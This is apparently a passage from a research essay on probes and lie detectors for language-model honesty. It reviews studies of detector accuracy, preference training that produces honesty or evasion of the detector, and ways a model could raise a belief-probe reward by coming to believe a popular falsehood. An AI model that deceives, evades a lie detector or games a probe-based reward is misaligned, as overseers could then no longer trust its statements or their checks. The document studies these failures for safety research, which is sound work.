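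The AUROC of both probes was still 0.75, so part of the problem was the threshold, which Cooney had set using ordinary conversations. Cooney also found a mistake in how Apollo's published code set its threshold. After he corrected it, the share of lies caught in the original role-play test fell from 96% to 73%. A language model that read the reasoning did best on the trained models, at 0.82, but the comparison favoured it because Cooney had used the same reasoning to verify the beliefs.

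More training data does not reliably solve the problem. Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, fine-tuned Gemma 3 models to say whether they had lied. AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the kinds of lie in the training data but reached only 0.70 to 0.75 on other kinds. Qwen3-235B, a larger model, reached 0.98 to 0.99 with simple prompts and no fine-tuning. One explanation they offer is that some of the "lies" were not lies, because a model playing a press officer may believe different things while in character. The detector would then have learned to spot a change of context. This problem with the labels is the same difficulty that the speaker reading faces.

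The evidence on probes is still changing. *Telling FIBS* (October 2026) reports that probes can detect deception that a model never puts into words. Its tests include eight fine-tuned versions of Qwen 3.6 27B.

### Training with a detector's labels

A developer who trusts a lie detector might also use it to train the model. Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, tested this on Llama 3.1 8B with about 65,000 invented scenarios. In one, the model runs an entertainment app that, according to its internal log, recommended unsuitable content to children. The company's finance chief asks whether anything unusual has happened. The truthful response describes the incident and the deceptive one denies it.

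They trained a logistic regression detector on middle-layer activations, using 5% of the examples with correct labels. The detector then helped to label the rest for preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of responses with one marked as better. The simulated labellers liked deceptive responses unless the detector flagged them:

- undetected deception: reward 2
- truth: reward 1
- detected deception: reward −1

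The chance that a labeller prefers the truthful response is

P(truth preferred) = e^(R_t) / (e^(R_t) + e^(R_d))

where R_t and R_d are the rewards for the truthful and deceptive responses. A labeller therefore prefers an undetected lie to the truth 73% of the time, but a detected one only 12% of the time. (Cundy and Gleave give the second figure as 5%, which does not follow from the rewards they list.)

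If the detector catches a fraction t of deceptive responses, their average reward is

2(1 − t) − t = 2 − 3t

The expected reward for lying falls below the reward for truth once t exceeds one-third, and at t = 0.9 it is −0.7. In practice, honesty required a much better detector than this break-even point suggests, and it also depended on the training method.

Cundy and Gleave recommend a detector that catches more than 90% of deceptive responses. With one that caught 95%, a model trained by reinforcement learning was deceptive in 8% of its responses, compared with 22% for Llama before this training. Models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters all became mostly honest with a detector this accurate. However, catching about 91% of the lies also meant wrongly flagging 1% of truthful responses, and catching over 99% meant wrongly flagging more than 10%.

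**Closeness to the original model.** The reinforcement learning method, GRPO, maximises the reward minus a penalty for changing the model:

J = R − β·D_KL(π ‖ π₀)

D_KL measures how far the trained model's output probabilities π have moved from those of a reference model π₀, and β sets the size of the penalty. The reference was Llama after a short round of fine-tuning on the preferred responses, and it rarely lied. When the detector caught about 70% of lies, deception fell towards zero as β increased, but β mattered much less when the detector caught about 90%. Developers may find it hard to keep the penalty large, because recent reasoning models are trained with ever smaller penalties.

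**Type of algorithm.** GRPO has the model write new responses during training and reinforces the ones that score well. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains it only on the fixed pairs in the dataset. With DPO, deception stayed below 25% for realistic detectors and was 15% with a detector that caught 82% of lies. The size of the penalty made little difference.

Models trained under other conditions still deceived. Even the favourable results come from one dataset, simulated labellers and fairly small models, so the exact thresholds may not apply to other systems.

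### What the labels count as a lie

A reward based on a lie detector can only teach a model what the detector learned from its labels. The studies in this section use different rules for deciding what counts as a lie.

| Study | A response counts as a lie if | The label depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, Harm Pressure | it is wrong, and the model is right when the question is neutral | fact, where the model knows it |
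| Cundy and Gleave | it contradicts what the prompt says | fact as stated in the prompt |
| Hopkins and colleagues | it contradicts the model's neutral answer, and a judge with the correct answer agrees that it is a lie | belief, checked against fact |
| Cooney | the model's reasoning shows that it believes the opposite | belief |

Cundy and Gleave chose their rule because it is unambiguous, and in their scenarios it probably agrees with belief. The model's only information about the invented company comes from the prompt, so it has no reason to doubt the log, and the character it plays has read the same log. Their detector could therefore be tracking what is true in the scenario, what the model believes or what the speaker believes. It is unlikely to be tracking common opinion, because the public has none about an invented company's records.

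The rules label the same answer differently when the prompt is wrong. Suppose a bakery's system prompt says that cakes bake at 450°F, but the model still believes the right temperature is 350°F. If a customer asks and the model answers "350°F", Cundy and Gleave's rule counts the answer as deceptive, although it is honest and true. If the model has instead come to believe 450°F, labels based on real-world facts would count its sincere answer as a lie. Training against that answer would teach the model the correct temperature, or at least to say it, but not to be more honest.

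Cundy and Gleave could test which of these their training rewards by adding prompts that contain errors the model would normally recognise. If the trained model repeated those errors more often than the original did, it would have learned to agree with its prompt. If it corrected the errors, the case for calling the result honesty would be much stronger.

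## What each reading implies for editing a model toward honesty

A developer who has found a truth direction can use it in three ways to try to make a model more honest. Steering adds the direction to the model's activations while it runs. Rewarding trains the model with higher rewards for assertions that score high on the probe. Selecting leaves the model unchanged, samples several answers and returns the one with the highest score. The same direction can have different effects in each use, and whether any of them makes the model more honest depends on what the direction encodes.

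### Adding a constant to every score

Suppose a probe gives a true statement a score of +2 and a false one −1, with the threshold at 0. Adding αw to an activation h changes its score to

w·(h + αw) + b = (w·h + b) + α|w|²

The added term is the same for every statement. If it equals 3, the true statement's score rises from +2 to +5 and the false one's from −1 to +2. Their order is the same, so the AUROC doesn't change, but both now count as true. So when a model is judging finished statements, steering it toward "true" makes it accept more false ones. Adarsh and colleagues switched models' True/False labels this way in almost all cases, except in Qwen, and Marks and Tegmark did much the same with statements about Spanish words.

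Zou and colleagues consider it a drawback that a fixed vector moves every activation the same way. One alternative they describe adds the vector when the activation already points along it and subtracts it otherwise. With a shift of 3, scores of +2 and −1 become +5 and −4, so the gap between them grows from 3 to 9. But a false statement that the probe wrongly scored above 0 also moves up, so the ranking of statements by score still doesn't improve.

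Removing the direction gives both statements the same score. *From Directions to Cones* (2025) uses removal to test whether a direction is a truth direction, on the grounds that removing it should turn a model's true answers into false ones. It also requires that more answers flip as α grows. The removal test seems too strict, because a model that had lost the distinction might guess instead of consistently giving false answers.

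### How a shift can still change the answer

A shift made before the model writes its answer can make the right answer more likely. Suppose the model is choosing between a right word and a wrong one, and without the shift its final layer gives them logits (the scores that determine their probabilities) of 1.0 and 1.5. The later layers might convert the shift into an extra 0.9 for the right word and 0.2 for the wrong one, for totals of 1.9 and 1.7. If these are the only two options, the probability of the right word rises from 38% to 55%.

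The shift carries no information about which word is right, so that information has to come from the rest of the activation or from the model's parameters. The later layers then have to combine it with the shift in a way that favors the right word. They may not do so for every question, and in Gemma the same shift had opposite effects before and after a conversation about chakras.

The best direction for steering a model toward honesty is probably not the best one for detecting falsehoods. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions Within and Across Language Models?*, compared a series of directions between the covariance-corrected probe and the plain difference of means. They set the strength of each direction so that all of them changed the model's predictions on neutral text by the same amount. In all three models, the best direction for steering was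 closer to the difference of means than the best direction for probing was. A sweep over layers gave results consistent with this in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. A developer might therefore want one direction for selecting answers and another for steering.

### Changing beliefs or changing speech

Correcting a model's false belief makes the model better informed and probably more truthful, but it may lie about the new belief as readily as it lied about the old one. Making a model honest means making its statements match its beliefs, which doesn't correct any beliefs that are mistaken.

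If a direction encodes belief, it marks claims as accepted, so adding it at a claim may make the model accept that claim. A model that was lying would then still state the falsehood, but would believe it. An edit meant to make the model honest should instead change how its beliefs affect what it says.

Zou and colleagues make a related distinction between concepts, such as truth, and functions, such as lying. They look for a concept by showing the model different statements, and for a function by having it do a task in two ways, in this case honestly and dishonestly. The resulting honesty direction is a more natural choice for steering than a truth direction, but it isn't specific to lies. In one example, their detector also reacted when the model explained why a false exam grade would not raise suspicion.

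### One false claim under the four readings

In an invented example, the lighthouse at Tarrow Head was built in 1874. A language model believes it was built in 1847, because it learned the date from a catalogue that swapped two digits. Most people say 1800, the date on the souvenirs. The model is playing a ferry captain who thinks the lighthouse dates from 1900, and it gives a visitor that date, which the model itself does not believe.

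This example uses the model's own error, "The lighthouse was built in 1847". It assumes that all four dates are among the sampled answers and that the direction encodes only one thing.

| The direction encodes | Selecting returns | Rewarding teaches the model to | Steering before the answer favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 1874 | give correct dates | correct dates of which the model has some record |
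| The model's belief | 1847 | say what it believes, or believe what it says | dates the model already accepts |
| Common opinion | 1800 | repeat what most people say | familiar dates |
| The speaker's belief | 1900 | stay sincere in character | dates the captain accepts, or a different character |

The steering column is the most speculative, because a shift may not have its intended effect.

If the truth reading is right, all three uses tend to replace 1847 with 1874, provided the model has some record of the correct date. This corrects errors but doesn't necessarily make the model honest. If a model learns to say 1874 because that answer is rewarded, but still uses 1847 in its own calculations, its answer is truthful but dishonest.

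On the belief reading, selection returns 1847. The visitor gets an honest but wrong answer, and a developer who checked it against the lighthouse's records would conclude that the edit had failed. Something similar would probably happen with the cake temperature, since Slocum and colleagues' probes scored most of their implanted falsehoods as true.

Rewarding the belief score is riskier because a model can raise it by changing either what it says or what it believes. Suppose the model gets a reward of 2 for a claim it believes and −1 for a claim it doesn't, plus 2 from visitors' approval whenever it gives the date on the souvenirs.

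| What the model believes | What it says | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1847 | 1847 | 2 |
| 1847 | 1800 | −1 + 2 = 1 |
| 1800 | 1800 | 2 + 2 = 4 |

Honesty earns more reward than lying, but believing the popular date earns the most. *Truthful AI* warned about this strategic delusion, but here a probe replaces the human judge.

Whether training would find this solution is uncertain. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) describes a study in which a probe fitted before training remained largely reliable even though its score was used as a reward, as long as no gradient passed through the probe to adjust the model's activations directly. It also cites a study in which reinforcement learning rotated the direction, although a probe refitted afterwards was as accurate as before. Neither result rules out delusion, because even a perfect belief probe would correctly classify the model as sincere if it had come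 to believe 1800.

If the direction encodes common opinion, the edited model outputs 1800. This failure would be hard to notice on ordinary test questions, where the model's accuracy might even rise. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* suggests that the probes it studies, and others like them, capture statements that are both true and widely accepted. If so, a correct date known only to specialists might score low.

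A probe can also learn the opinions of whoever labelled its training data. *Features as Rewards* (2026) used probes to reward a model for retracting or correcting false claims in its answers. It trained the probes on labels from another language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, so that developers would not have to pay for Gemini's judgement each time. If Gemini had learned the date from the souvenirs, such a probe might reward the model for replacing 1847 with 1800.

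On the speaker reading, selection returns the captain's answer, 1900, which the model was already giving. Steering might instead change the speaker. If the direction partly encodes a reliable kind of author, as the persona hypothesis suggests, the model might stop writing like the captain and answer as a historian would. The historian's date could well be right, but it would be another character's belief and not necessarily the model's. This difference matters less in an ordinary conversation, where the character is an assistant whose beliefs may be the same as the model's.

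A direction could also encode a mixture of what the model believes and what the speaker endorses. With the weights from the first section, belief adds 9 to an answer's score and endorsement adds 1, so selecting by score returns 1847, the answer the model believes. If a long conversation raised the contribution of endorsement above 9, the same procedure would return 1900, the speaker's answer.

### When the direction encodes the expected answer

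None of the four readings covers a direction that encodes the answer a task calls for. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) shows how a probe can pick up that answer. In a simple game, the prompt gives a model a secret value, either 0 or 1. The model should report this value to an ally and the opposite value to a rival.

A probe fitted only on conversations with allies cannot separate the true value from the expected answer, because the two are always the same there. With rivals they are always opposite, so the probe's AUROCs for the true value and the expected answer must add up to 1. In versions of Gemma-2-9B trained to deceive rivals, the probe's AUROC for the true value with rivals averaged 0.006 at the final layer. Using this probe to correct the model's answers would tend to restore the lies. Probes fitted on conversations with both allies and rivals had an AUROC of 1.000, so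 the true value could still be read from the model's activations.

Testing a probe on more honest conversations would not reveal the problem. Jayabahu fitted two probes for Llama-3.1-8B, one on conversations with allies and one on conversations with both allies and rivals. Both were perfect on new conversations with allies, but on the same set of conversations with rivals, the first had an AUROC of 0.080 and the second 0.986. The probes fitted on both kinds of conversation also had about twice as many examples. The game makes the truth easier to find, because the prompt states the value and a probe may only be detecting a stored copy of it. But the lesson for editing is fairly general. If the training data contain only situations in which the model should tell the truth, the direction may point the wrong way in the situations where the developer wants to use it.

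### Do models say what they do not believe?

The test models in the previous section were dishonest by design. For ordinary question answering, the usual evidence of dishonesty is that probes are more accurate than the model's answers, which suggests that the model encodes correct answers that it doesn't give. *Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023) examined disagreements between probes and answers in two early models, GPT-2 XL and GPT-J. In one example, the model gave "yes" a probability of 70% when asked whether Sting is a police officer, while a probe gave that answer only a 10% chance of being correct.

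They sorted the disagreements into three classes.

| Class | The model's own answer | The probe |
|---|---|---|
| Confabulation | confidently wrong | unsure |
| "Deception" | confidently wrong | confidently right |
| Heterogeneity | better on some questions | better on others |

The quotation marks are theirs, because a confident disagreement does not show an intention to mislead. This class was common only on CREAK, a set of true and false claims, where the probe also made many errors. On the other datasets, either the model or the probe usually had low confidence. On SciQ, a set of science questions, GPT-J's own answers were 84.1% accurate, the probe 88.6%, and a weighted average of the two 90.5%. If the probe were only reading answers that the model knew but withheld, adding the model's own answers should not have improved accuracy.

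The probe also had the advantage of being trained on each task. When Liu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 XL on correct answers and then asked it the questions, the model outperformed the probe on two of the three datasets.

A model can also appear to hide what it knows because its threshold for choosing an answer is in the wrong place. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, asked a 0.6-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 whether conclusions followed from their premises. Half of the 1,200 conclusions did, but the model answered YES every time. A probe on its activations distinguished the two kinds of conclusion with an AUROC of 0.96. The model's output also carried most of this information, since the margin by which it preferred YES to NO had an AUROC of 0.89, but that margin was positive in every case.

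This reverses the earlier shift. If a valid conclusion has a margin of +5 and an invalid one +2, the model answers YES to both. Subtracting 3 changes the margins to +2 and −1, which makes both answers correct. Shifting the margins by one fitted constant raised accuracy from 50% to 81%, and putting four worked examples in the prompt had about the same effect. A constant shift can therefore improve a model's answers without changing the order of its scores, which may explain some of the gains from steering.

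Villuri and colleagues distinguish this from concealment, in which a probe identifies the right answer but the output margin does not. They found little concealment. The probe's AUROC was 0.076 higher than the margin's in the smallest model and only 0.008 higher in an 8-billion-parameter one. The smallest model preferred YES even before any training to please users, so it had not learned this preference as a way of hiding its verdicts. But the experiments used artificial logic problems. A probe given conclusions without their premises also still reached 0.82, so some of the signal reflected only how plausible a sentence sounded.

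The format of a test can also produce a gap. On TruthfulQA, the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA-2-Chat gave the highest probability to the correct answer on 30% of questions. When Zou and colleagues asked it how truthful each answer was, its accuracy rose to 59%, and scores taken from its internal states reached 66% to 70%. They attribute the 30% result largely to dishonesty. But asking the model directly removes most of the difference, and an answer can be probable as text even if the model would not rate it as truthful.

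The best evidence that models know more than they express comes from *Inside-Out*, in which Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) sampled 1,000 answers to each of about 1,700 questions. They measured how often each scoring method ranked a correct answer above a wrong one. A probe did better than the answers' probabilities and better than asking the model whether each answer was true. Its relative advantage over the best of these alternatives averaged 40%, ranging from 14% in Llama to 57% in Gemma.

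One question was who makes the Volvo B58, which is a bus. B58 is also the name of a BMW engine, and Gemma gave "BMW" a probability of 76%, but the probe ranked "Volvo Buses" and "Volvo" above every BMW answer. In about 7% of cases, a model never produced the correct answer in 1,000 attempts, although the probe ranked it above every wrong one. Gekhman and colleagues compare this to a person with a word on the tip of their tongue. On that account, there is a real gap between what the model encodes and what it outputs, but the model isn't lying, and editing it along an honesty direction would be the wrong remedy.

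### Selecting answers by internal score

Selecting among sampled answers uses this extra knowledge without changing the model. In recent studies, it has usually helped only a little when the model writes its own answers. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) sampled 32 answers per question from Qwen3-14B and compared the highest-scoring answer with the most common one. In *Correctness Is a Direction*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) sampled five answers per question and selected among them using a direction they had fitted to multiple-choice science questions.

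| Study and questions | Accuracy with an ordinary choice | Choosing the highest internal score | If a perfect judge chose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gekhman and colleagues, facts about people and products | 22.0% (most common answer) | 23.7% | 44.3% |
| *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, TriviaQA | 77.1% (most common answer) | 77.8% | 87.9% |
| *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, Natural Questions | 49.2% (most common answer) | 45.8% | 69.5% |
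| Armstrong and colleagues, TriviaQA | 36.0% (model's first choice) | 35.3% | 46.7% |

The last column shows that the correct answer was often among the candidates but the score failed to pick it. In other cases, the model had not produced the correct answer, so no selection method could return it. When Gekhman and colleagues added the correct answer to the candidates in those cases, the probe's accuracy rose from 23.7% to 32.0%.

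Results are much better when the model is given candidate answers. Armstrong and colleagues raised Llama-3.1-8B's multiple-choice accuracy from 29% to 80% with a direction fitted to 50 TruthfulQA questions. But the baseline again took the most probable text as the model's answer, which underestimates how well a model does when asked to judge the answers. The direction may also exploit a pattern in the benchmark, for example by favoring the less popular answer. A direction fitted to science questions raised three smaller models' TruthfulQA scores by only 5 to 13 points. On HellaSwag, where the task is to choose a sensible ending to a text, it lowered all three models' scores by 11 to 27 points.

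Internal scores can also select for an answer's form. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) used a probe to choose among four sampled answers to each of 39 questions. The probe picked a correct answer 34 times, compared with 23 expected by chance, but a method that used only visible features, such as length and whether there was a final-answer line, picked one 35 times. In a second test, where all four answers had a usable format, the probe picked correctly on 27 of 32 questions, compared with about 21 expected by chance, so its scores also carried some information about correctness.

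Results in mathematics are more encouraging. *CLUE* (2025) scored 64 solutions to each problem by how close their activations were to those of earlier successes and failures, which does not require a truth direction. On the 30 problems from the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, a small Nemotron model's most common answer was right 56.7% of the time. Counting only the 16 best-scoring solutions to each problem raised this to 70.0%, a difference of four problems.

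These studies measure accuracy, so they show whether selection corrects errors, not whether it makes a model more honest. If a model has no correct belief to report, the honest answer is that it does not know. Sadeghi and Becker tested steering toward that answer, using a direction for "unknown" instead of one for truth. For each question, they took a model's most likely answer and five more sampled answers. Among the questions where all six were wrong, they separated errors the model kept repeating from errors it rarely repeated.

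Steering made the models decline to answer 18 to 44 percentage points more often on the rarely repeated errors, but only 2 to 5 points more often on the repeated ones. It seldom produced a correct answer, even when one had appeared among the samples. This makes it a poor way to correct mistakes, but it is roughly what an honesty edit should do. A model that gives the same wrong answer every time may well believe it, so saying "I don't know" would misreport its belief. However, steering can also make a model decline questions it would have answered correctly. Steering only the questions a probe had flagged made this less frequent, but met the researchers' target in only one of the three models.
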